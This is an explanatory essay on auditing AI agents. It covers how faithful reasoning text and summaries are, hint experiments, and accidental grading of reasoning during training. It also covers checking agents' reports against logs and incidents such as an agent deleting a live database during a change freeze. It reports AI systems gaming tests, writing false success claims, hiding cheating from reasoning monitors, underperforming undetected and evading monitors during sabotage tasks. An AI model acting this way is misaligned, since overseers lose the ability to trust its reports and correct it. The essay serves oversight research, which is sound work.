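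*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, avoids relying on reasoning summaries by scoring only the final answers. The OpenAI model in the study used between 1,700 and 3,500 reasoning tokens per case on average, but its summaries were empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the prompt. If a researcher had counted empty summaries as failures to disclose something, the results would have reflected the prompt as much as the model. Scoring only the answers therefore seems right. A paper can still report what summaries contain, provided it doesn't describe the result as a measurement of the model's reasoning.

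### Reasons for hiding the reasoning

Anthropic's main concern is distillation, which means training a model on the output of a rival's model. The company describes operations that use thousands of fake accounts, and argues that the resulting models can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. OpenAI cited competitive advantage in 2024, and Willison took this to mean that it wanted to stop others from training on reasoning it had spent money to develop.

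Providers also cite safety. A model may work through harmful details before it declines a request, and showing the full reasoning would reveal those details to the user.

When OpenAI launched o1, it gave another argument for hiding the raw reasoning. If customers can read that reasoning, a company has a reason to train the model to make it polite and presentable. The model might then learn to leave out thoughts that a safety monitor needs to see. Unpolished reasoning is more useful as evidence, but only to people who have access to it.

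As a developer, Willison felt that hiding how a model had handled a complex prompt was "a big step backwards". McCanna warned people to consider the missing text before promising anyone an audit trail. He said they could still record inputs, outputs and actions, but not the reasoning behind them.

Providers have good reasons not to show raw reasoning to every customer, but those reasons are much weaker for an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and reads a few hundred runs on the provider's premises. Such an auditor poses little risk of large-scale copying, and confidential reading doesn't show customers harmful details. The concern that companies would train models to polish any reasoning they display is harder to dismiss, because a company might also train its models to look good to auditors. Rules against training on the audited text would help.

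### Checking summaries against the raw text

An auditor with access to the raw reasoning can measure how much a summary leaves out or changes. The auditor, not the provider, should draw runs at random from a full list that includes runs with empty summaries. For each run, the provider supplies the raw reasoning and the summary the customer received, not a newly generated one, which may differ.

Before seeing the summary, a reader lists the facts in the full reasoning that could change what someone does about the run or concludes from it, such as a doubt about a result, a rule the model noticed, or a decision not to mention something. A reader who saw the summary first would tend to find the facts it contains. The reader then marks each fact as kept, dropped or changed. A fact counts as kept only if the summary preserves its degree of certainty, so a guess stated as fact counts as changed.

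Suppose the auditor draws 50 runs and lists 400 facts.

| Type of fact | In the raw text | Kept | Dropped | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps taken and their results | 240 | 186 | 50 | 4 |
| Doubts and guesses | 90 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Rules and instructions noticed | 50 | 22 | 25 | 3 |
| Decisions not to tell the user something | 20 | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 400 | 252 | 130 | 18 |

The summaries kept 63% of the facts overall. They kept about 78% of the steps and results but only 20% of the decisions not to tell the user something, which is the most serious problem and can't be seen from the average. Five of the 50 runs had empty summaries, which accounted for 40 of the dropped facts. Without those runs, the summaries kept 70% of the facts. The auditor should report both the 63% and 70% figures, because a provider would fix empty summaries and poor summaries in different ways.

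The auditor also has to check whether the raw text supports each claim in the summary. Suppose the 45 non-empty summaries make 300 claims, of which 18 are the changed facts and six have no basis in the reasoning. Then 24 claims, or 8%, are bad. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), a paper on training models to condense their own reasoning, uses similar measures called source-item recall and bad-item rate. It also counts summaries cut off by a length limit, which an auditor should record separately too.

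Research on other kinds of summary suggests that reasoning summaries will contain more omissions than errors. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), GPT-5's summaries scored 96.4 for faithfulness to the source but 81.7 for completeness. Completeness ranged from 70.1 for interviews to 91.2 for healthcare conversations, so a result from coding runs may not hold for customer service.

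Deciding what counts as a fact takes judgement, so a second reader should repeat the work on some runs. If the readers disagree about, say, 8 of 80 facts, the auditor can report the results under both readings. The auditor should also calculate uncertainty from the number of runs, because facts from the same run are not independent. Suppose the 20 decisions not to tell the user something came from 12 runs, and the summaries of nine of those runs gave no sign of the decisions. That is 75% of the runs, but with only 12 runs the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%.

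Fifty random runs are also too few to catch rare behaviour. If an agent plans to falsify a result in one run in a hundred, a random sample of 50 will contain no such run about 60% of the time. The auditor can search the raw reasoning of many more runs for signs of such plans, then check the summaries of the runs that contain them. The overall percentages should exclude these runs, since the auditor chose them for their content.

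## How far the full reasoning text explains the computation

An auditor who reads the raw reasoning no longer depends on a summariser, but even the full text may not describe how the model reached its answer.

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. If the model has 100,000 tokens to choose from, each choice conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while the calculation behind it can involve billions of numbers, so the text can record only a tiny part of the calculation.

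Even when the reasoning text leaves out some causes of an answer, it still affects the answer, because the model takes in its earlier reasoning each time it writes another token. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won’t Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting invented thoughts into the reasoning of three models. Across 45,000 samples, the inserted thoughts reliably changed the answers.

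In 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. That method is correct, but it differs from the one the model had used. Because the model gave this explanation after answering, the example shows that a model's account can differ from its computation, but not how often reasoning text written before the answer does.

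### The hint experiment

Researchers can't compare reasoning text with the whole computation, so they usually add one cause that they control and check whether the text mentions it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the answer changes to that option, the hint probably influenced it. They then read the reasoning for any mention of the hint. The faithfulness rate is

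F = M / C,

where C is the number of answers that changed to the hinted option and M is the number of those in which the reasoning mentions the hint.

Suppose researchers ask 200 questions, 60 answers change to the hinted option, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those 60. F is 25%. The other 140 answers don't count because there is no evidence that the hint affected them. Some answers also change by chance. If repeating the questions without a hint changes six answers to the hinted options, only about 54 changes are due to the hint, and the true rate could be as high as 15 in 54, or 28%.

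In 2025 Anthropic ran this experiment on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Another told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and gave it the answer. When Claude used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for R1. For the group that included the unauthorised access hint, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that omitted the hints was substantially longer on average, so the models were not leaving them out to save space.

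In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with six types of misleading hint. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested. For these cases, he compared the reasoning with the visible answer by searching both for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
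| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Young's program found words such as "professor", "pattern" or "source" in the reasoning in about 88% of cases. This is far more than in Anthropic's experiment, but the two studies measured different things. Young's program could count reasoning that only repeated the question as a mention of the hint, and the model might have given some of the wrong answers even without a hint. Young says that he did not directly measure faithfulness, only whether the reasoning or the answer mentioned the hint when the other didn't. He also cites his own finding that the choice of classifier can shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

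The comparison between the two texts is more reliable, because Young applied the same word list to both. Someone who read only the answers would have missed more than half of the cases. Across models, the share of cases with hint-related words only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used none of the words in its 819 answers, although they appeared in 93% of its reasoning texts.

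Asking a model afterwards does not reliably show what influenced its answer. When Hao and colleagues asked models to explain answers that inserted thoughts had changed, more than 90% of the explanations for the most extreme hints left out the influence and gave unrelated reasons. Yet in an experiment with more than 9,000 test cases on 11 models, models that almost never mentioned a hint unprompted said they had noticed it when asked directly. The wording of the question may explain the difference, since a direct question names the hint and a request for an explanation lets the model choose what to mention. But when the researchers required models to report hints, the models also reported some that did not exist, and their accuracy fell.

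### Correct answers with invalid working

A correct answer does not show that the written steps lead to it, even when nobody plants a hint. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this with artificial school arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. They trained small models only on valid solutions of up to 15 operations, then gave them longer problems.

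| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid working | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, about half of the invalid solutions contained no error that a reader could find without checking the problem. In a typical one, a step used the wrong quantity. The answer can still be right, for example if a marsh has 21 manatees with 21 salivary glands each and the step uses the first number in place of the second.

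In another test, the researchers trained a model on solutions whose opening steps they had scrambled into an unreadable block. With the lightest scrambling, the model was as accurate as one trained on clean solutions, although none of its own working passed the check. Badly garbled text can evidently still help a model calculate.

These models had 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and were tiny by current standards. Puduppully and colleagues also stress that they did not measure faithfulness. An invalid solution might be a faithful record of a mistake that happened to cancel out. The practical lesson for an investigator is to check each important step against the files or data it refers to, especially when the task was longer or stranger than those anyone had tested the model on.

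### How training shapes reasoning text

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Suppose a coding model cheats on a test in two runs, and its reasoning mentions the cheating only in the first. A grader that checks only the test result gives both runs full marks, but one that also checks the reasoning may penalise the first run. Training would then favour cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention.

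OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models often stated plainly in their reasoning that they meant to cheat, in phrases such as "Let's hack", and that another model could detect this. But when the company applied strong supervision directly to the reasoning, models could learn to hide the intention and keep cheating.

Reasoning text can be incomplete even when the grader never sees it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its reasoning text and so mention more of what influenced it. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings their reasoning mentioned using the hint in under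 2% of cases. It often contained a long argument that the wrong answer was right.

Training can also make the reasoning text more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) took three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor and rewarded them for reasoning that helps predict their own output. All three became easier to monitor. The method doesn't train the model against a monitor, so it avoids giving the model an incentive to hide things from one. But reasoning that predicts an output well may still omit what caused it.

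### Accidental grading

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that graders had seen reasoning they were not meant to see. Anthropic disclosed this in April in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 also had an earlier, much smaller exposure near the end of its training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after that first error.

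Redwood thinks a few hours' work could have revealed the larger problem. If 8% of the inputs to a grader contain reasoning, someone who reads 100 random inputs has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing it. An automated check could change the reasoning in a finished run, leave everything else the same, and have the grader score it again. If the score changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the grader is reading the reasoning.

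In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect such errors and found them in its own past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of runs. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially reduced monitorability, meaning how well a reader or monitoring program can detect properties of the model's behaviour, such as misconduct.

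Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence on the effects of accidentally grading its models' reasoning during training. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and the company's monitorability measure stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no effect on the measure. The reviewer mostly agreed with the company and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had raised.

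The remaining concern is about rare remarks. Suppose the reasoning mentions a harmful goal in one of every thousand affected runs, and the grader lowers the score only in those runs. That would be 15 in every million runs overall. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without visibly changing the average measures. Whether so few runs could have that effect depends partly on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer put the chance that the error had suppressed mentions of harmful goals or similar matters at perhaps 3%, and added that the evidence would not convince someone who assumed OpenAI had selected it to reassure readers.

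Redwood also warns against treating accidental grading of the reasoning as the main danger. Training on a model's visible answers can change its reasoning text too, because habits learned in one carry over to the other. Companies also train new models partly on text from old ones, which can pass on a tendency to leave things out. Training could therefore have shaped a model's reasoning even if no grader saw it.

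### Reasoning without text

Some relevant processing never reaches the text. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, published by Transformer, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, Anthropic's tools for examining internal computation indicated that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, though it had not written this in its reasoning. A newer Anthropic tool, the J-lens, reads another set of internal patterns, but these are only a subset of the model's computation (Bergmann, 2026, *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*). The internal values from a finished run are usually gone, but someone with the model and the exact text of the run can recompute them closely.

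Newer models can also do more between one written token and the next. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

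OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reported that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, but this doesn't make the reasoning text a better record of its computation. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

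The reason monitorability fell is less clear. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported in September that Astra used a new technique, which an anonymous source called recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do more computation without writing it down. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation, roughly how much it can work out in one step, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems.

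Gizmodo reported that OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to the model's greater intelligence, not its architecture, but both may matter. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reasoned better without text after some changes in architecture, and also when they had lower perplexity (better prediction of ordinary text). The study used imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gathered more evidence on perplexity and asked every leading company to publish how perplexity relates to what its models can do without written reasoning. OpenAI has established the decline in Astra's case but has not shown publicly how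 much of it came from the architecture.

### When the text is most informative

The hint experiments are strong evidence against treating reasoning text as a full explanation of a model's computation. A model can use a hint, omit it from the text and write a plausible argument for the same answer. But copying a hinted answer takes so little computation that a model can do it without writing anything about the hint. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid mentioning its real reasoning.

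Investigators often have a narrower question, such as whether the agent meant to break a rule, and reasoning text has a better record on such questions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring reasoning text as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. In the Hugging Face affair, agents wrote openly in their reasoning about falsifying tool records. Such remarks don't have to explain the whole computation to be useful, since investigators can use them to find actions to check.

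The argument from difficulty is that a calculation can pass through only a limited number of layers before the model writes a token, so a long series of steps that depend on one another has to go through the text. If a model can solve a problem only with written reasoning, that reasoning must contain something useful. But the scrambled solutions show that a reader may not be able to follow it, and harder tasks do not necessarily produce more faithful text. Anthropic found lower faithfulness on harder questions, and Puduppully and colleagues found more invalid working on longer problems.

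A hard task can include easy decisions, so the relevant question is whether the particular thought needs several written steps. An agent may need pages of reasoning to repair a database but none to decide not to mention a failed test. A plan to move data through four accounts over 60 tool calls, keeping each transfer below an alarm limit, is much harder to carry out without notes. If the reasoning text contains no such plan, an investigator can put more weight on that absence than on the absence of a decision to leave out the failed test, provided that the model cannot manage the plan without reasoning text and the agent had nowhere else to keep notes, such as a file.

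### Inferring from a written or missing thought

A thought in the raw reasoning shows that the model wrote those words at that point. If the harness kept them in the model's context, they could also influence what came next. They do not prove that the thought caused the later action, or that its claims about the world are true. A model may write down an idea in order to reject it, or repeat an instruction from a web page. The evidence that a thought caused an action is much stronger if the model writes down a specific plan and the agent then carries it out. In the earlier invented example of the 14 skipped tests, a remark that the user only wanted the errors gone would suggest a motive. If the agent added the skip markers straight after that remark, there would be a strong case that it cheated deliberately.

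How much a reader can infer from a thought's absence from the reasoning text depends on how often the model writes such thoughts down when it has reason to. Suppose an agent cheats deliberately in 100 of 1,000 runs, and nine of the other 900 contain a remark that reads like an admission but is not one. The table compares a model that writes down its intention to cheat in 60% of cheating runs with one that does so in 25%.

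| | Model that writes it 60% of the time | Model that writes it 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs with an admission | 60 | 25 |
| Other runs with an apparent admission | 9 | 9 |
| Chance of cheating if an admission appears | 87% | 74% |
| Cheating runs without an admission | 40 | 75 |
| Other runs without one | 891 | 891 |
| Chance of cheating if no admission appears | 4% | 8% |

Before reading the model's reasoning, the investigator would put the chance of cheating at 10%. An admission would raise that estimate a great deal for either model. Finding no admission would lower it to 4% for the more candid model but only to 8% for the other. If training had taught a model never to write admissions, finding none would leave the estimate at about 10%.

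To estimate how often a model's reasoning mentions its cheating, an auditor can give the model tasks in which cheating is possible, identify the cheating from changed files, and check the reasoning in each case. The result holds only for that version of the model and for similar tasks. A rate measured on multiple-choice questions with hints is weak evidence of how often an agent's reasoning would mention deleting backups.

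METR's work on GPT-5 shows that a lack of signs of misconduct in a model's reasoning can be some evidence that there was none. METR judged it unlikely that the model was deliberately underperforming, partly because of a review of its reasoning. The same review found cheating, which makes this judgment more credible because it shows that the model's reasoning often did reveal misconduct. METR also drew on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading.

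An investigator can sometimes avoid relying on the reasoning text by applying the hint experiment to the incident. Suppose an agent deleted a folder after reading an email that contained hidden instructions, and its reasoning never mentions them. The investigator restores the original state in an isolated copy of the system, then runs the agent 20 times with the original email and 20 times with the hidden instructions removed from it. If the agent deletes the folder in 17 of the runs with the instructions and 1 of the runs without them, the instructions almost certainly make deletion more likely. The test needs the same model version, tools and context as the original run. It can't rule out that the original run was one of the few in which the agent would have deleted the folder anyway.

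## Checking an agent's own report against what it did

An agent's final report is usually easier to check than its reasoning, because most statements in the report are about files, commands or messages that other systems also record. A checker can test each statement separately.

### Ten claims from the invented run

The checker starts by splitting the report into statements that can be true or false on their own. "I fixed the bug and all tests pass" contains two. For each statement, the checker names a record that could settle it and that the agent did not write, such as a mail server's list of sent messages. The agent's notes don't count, even if it wrote them while doing the work. Naming the record in advance makes it harder to accept whatever evidence is at hand. The checker then compares the statement with the record and marks it as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

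Suppose the agent in the invented coding run made ten claims.

| Claim | Record to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It changed only the invoice module | All files from before and after the run | Supported |
| It corrected a rounding rule | The same files | Supported |
| It installed no new packages | Package lists from before and after | Supported |
| It ran the whole suite after its last edit | The harness's log of commands and times | Supported |
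| The suite took 48 seconds | The test runner's output | Supported |
| It saved the work on a new branch | The code repository | Supported |
| It sent no data to outside services | The network log | Supported |
| All 212 tests pass | The test runner's output | Contradicted: 14 skipped |
| The failures began after a server update | The server's update log, which has expired | Unverifiable |
| The bug caused last month's customer complaints | None available | Unverifiable |

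Verifying a claim that something did not happen requires a complete record. If the network log had gaps, the checker would have to mark the claim about outside services as unverifiable. The file comparison also shows that the agent did not change the test files, so somebody had marked the 14 skipped tests for skipping before the run.

The checker has found one false claim, but the error rate depends on how to count the two unverifiable ones. Leaving them out gives one in eight, or 12.5%. Counting them as correct gives 10%, and counting them as false gives 30%. Leaving them out assumes that unverifiable claims are false as often as the rest, and they may well be false more often. Counting them as correct would let a company lower its agent's error rate by keeping fewer logs. The checker should therefore publish all three counts (seven correct, one false and two unverifiable) and not just a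 percentage.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer-service agents told simulated customers with the database behind the tau2-bench test. In one example, an agent announced a $686 refund that did not appear in the database. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a false claim of success, 753 with an admission of failure or a similar message, and 361 with an ambiguous message. False claims made up 36% of all failed runs, or 45% if the ambiguous runs are excluded and 56% if they are counted as false.

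### Real work behind false claims

Many of the false claims agents make are about work they really did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved.

One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" on a live service. The health check had passed, but it had tested an older version, and the new one had not started. Another agent ran a code-checking program, kept only the line of output with the number of files checked (236), and reported "All clean". That line was evidence only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. In another case, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally,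 but the plugin hung when the user tried it.

A checker therefore has to confirm that a record of success concerns the same version, under the same conditions, as the claim. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), a very small case study, re-examined ten claims that code in one live system had been fixed. Four failed a check that the named code existed and that other code called it. Two of those four failed mainly because the agent had given the wrong location for the fix.

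Yang and colleagues suggest that agents put this information in the report itself. Next to each important claim, the agent would list the version, the test conditions, the supporting record and anything it had not yet checked. The user with the plugin would then have known that only the simulated start had worked.

### How common false reports are

Yang and colleagues also checked 435 work reports, sampled regardless of whether a user had complained. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 contained more than one. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs, so the rate in private company projects may differ.

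*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), another study of SWE-chat, reports a much worse figure. A person searched the session logs for actions supporting 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, and found none for 63 of them. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, although it had searched the test files but never run them. However, these claims were harder than average to check, and the person had to answer yes or no, so unverifiable claims counted as unsupported. The two figures don't conflict, because the first is a share of reports and the second is a share of difficult claims.

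Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how much the reports left out. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a complete report would be as long as the log. More worrying, when an agent departed from its original plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than its actions. A checker should therefore be especially careful with claims that repeat a step from the plan.

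Checking the claims in a report can't reveal what the agent left out. To find omissions, the checker has to list the important actions in the log, such as deletions, payments and messages, and look for each one in the report. If the task had a defined scope, the checker can also compare that scope with what the agent covered.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports with what the agents had done, using 12 models. They asked agents to review sets of files, for example to find security problems, and to explain how they had scoped the review. The test was lenient, since a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line found nowhere else. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 53% of those runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review, and in another 28%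 it did not mention the gap.

Counting omissions can change which model looks more misleading. In incomplete runs, Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim 10% of the time, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok also failed to mention the gap in 66% of these runs, which Opus never did. With both counted, Grok misled the reader in 76% of incomplete runs and Opus in 59%.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to delegate work to subagents (helper agents that handle part of a task) increased the number of files read, but it did not make the reports on incomplete reviews more honest. The researchers built the five tasks to be demanding, so these rates do not apply to agents' work in general.

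*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of these, 23% involved an inaccurate report by the agent about its own work. Episodes became less frequent over time, but the share involving inaccurate reports grew. The count excludes false reports that developers never noticed.

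### When the check is wrong

A test score is also a short report on what an agent did, and it can be too high or too low. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples of problems that a final pass or fail had hidden. Some agents raised their scores by finding the answers online, copying a later version of the code from the project's history, or changing the grading program to report success. Others scored too low because a tool was missing or the grader was too strict. Even a deserved pass may hide a serious error, such as a customer-service agent charging or refunding more than double the correct amount. About half of the passing solutions on one coding test were not good enough for a project's maintainers to accept.

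Kirgis and colleagues then examined tau-Bench Airline, a customer-service test. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, had AI models judge whether the grading was right, and checked the results by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were flawed. Nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding the flawed tasks raised the average score across 13 models, measured as the share of tasks an agent completes in all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

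Advani's results come from the successor to that test. If the successor inherited some of the errors, a few of the "false" claims of success may have been true. A checker who finds a contradiction should confirm that the record is right before blaming the agent.

The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both old models, scored about the same, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy. Kirgis and colleagues argue that log reading would still be necessary with better tests, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find.

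AI checkers also make mistakes. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a study of methods for checking agents that operate a computer, an agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two standard checkers passed the run, and only inspecting the application's stored media revealed the error. The same two checkers marked another run as a failure, although the playback database confirmed that the agent had queued the right items in the right order. An AI checker found support for 67% of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's 99 claims, while the person found support for 36%.

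Better instructions help a model detect false claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a guide to common kinds of false claim, and it found 87% of the false claims in their sample. Of the claims it flagged, 91% were false. The same model found only 60% of the false claims when given a one-line request. The researchers warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors, and they recommend that a person review the claims it flags.

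### Summaries that change the source

Agents also report on what they have read, and those reports can be checked against the original text. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models faithfully summarise a document when its main claim conflicts with what they have learned. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents, with each document presented as the result of a large study. The documents in a pair differed only in their main claim, which the models would accept in one version and reject in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if the model added a separate note of disagreement.

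All the models with safety or preference training were less faithful to the document versions they would reject. When asked only for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99% of the documents it would accept and 67% of the others. Across the models studied, the gap ranged from 4 to 32 percentage points and tended to be larger in more capable models. On political and moral questions, where the models had no firm view, the gap was small.

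For someone relying on a summary, the type of failure matters more than the overall rate. On documents about safety and social bias, Claude often refused to summarise, which the reader can see. The open-weight model Tulu-3 70B more often reversed the document's claim without signalling it. Such reversals rose from 6% to 47% of its summaries of these documents after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reading a model's reasoning would not reliably reveal the change either. When GPT-4o altered a claim, its reasoning usually discussed structure or style and never whether the claim was true.

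The documents were artificial, and many of their claims were false or harmful. But a fraud investigator or a doctor may need an accurate account of a false statement. GPT-5's high faithfulness scores on ordinary conversations give little assurance that it will report such statements accurately. A checker should sample some documents with surprising or objectionable claims and compare each main claim with the original.

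### Two false reports about deleted data

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that rolling the database back to an earlier version would not work. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that he had been told all versions of the database were gone. He then found that the rollback did work.

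Lemkin could test this claim only by attempting the recovery. Replit's guide, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback that also reversed database changes, but that description referred to the development environment. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones only after the incident. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced improvements to rollbacks.

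OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, still refers to "permanent data loss", although that false account has been corrected.

An agent named Ash made the opposite mistake, reporting that it had deleted something that still existed. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make agents fail in a live test environment. One researcher gave Ash a fictional password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset the email setup on its own machine. This cut off its access to the account, and Ash reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website. A checker who looked only at Ash's machine would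 have found no email and marked the claim as supported.

### Finding the cause

A false claim may result from a failed tool, lost context, pressure to appear successful or deliberate deception. Different records help to distinguish them.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool | The tool returned "success", but nothing changed in the receiving system | The tool returned an error, and the model received it |
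| Lost context | The result was missing from the text the model had when it wrote the report | The result was still in that text |
| Pressure to appear successful | Over many runs, the errors nearly always make the work look more complete | The agent also reports finished work as unfinished |
| Deliberate deception | The reasoning contains the truth and a plan to hide it, or the agent altered evidence | The agent disclosed the problem elsewhere to the same reader |

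Some false claims are ordinary mistakes. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 instead of 10.

In the invented run, the test runner correctly reported 14 skipped tests, so the tool did not fail. If that result was still in the model's context when it wrote its report, lost context does not explain the false report either. An investigator could then have the model rewrite the report 20 times from the same point. If it claims in 16 of them that all tests passed, the error reflects a stable tendency rather than a chance slip, though this would not show that the model intended to deceive.

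*AgentSWE* (2026) compares the final reports of agents that build or improve other agents with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Patterns like this are evidence of pressure rather than carelessness alone, because careless agents would presumably also sometimes report finished work as unfinished. One agent called its work complete and validated, with every citation checked, just after the grader had told it that no citations matched. Having that feedback does not by itself prove that the agent was being deceptive.

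Smyth and colleagues made sure all the files would fit in each model's context, so a lack of space cannot explain why agents left some unread. They suspect, but did not test, that training rewards reports that look complete because graders can't always tell whether the agent did the work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its model o3, and began rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. Yet its later GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 94% of incomplete reviews.

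Training pressure may explain why a model deceives people, just as a sales target may explain why an employee falsifies an order. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them "or appear to do so".

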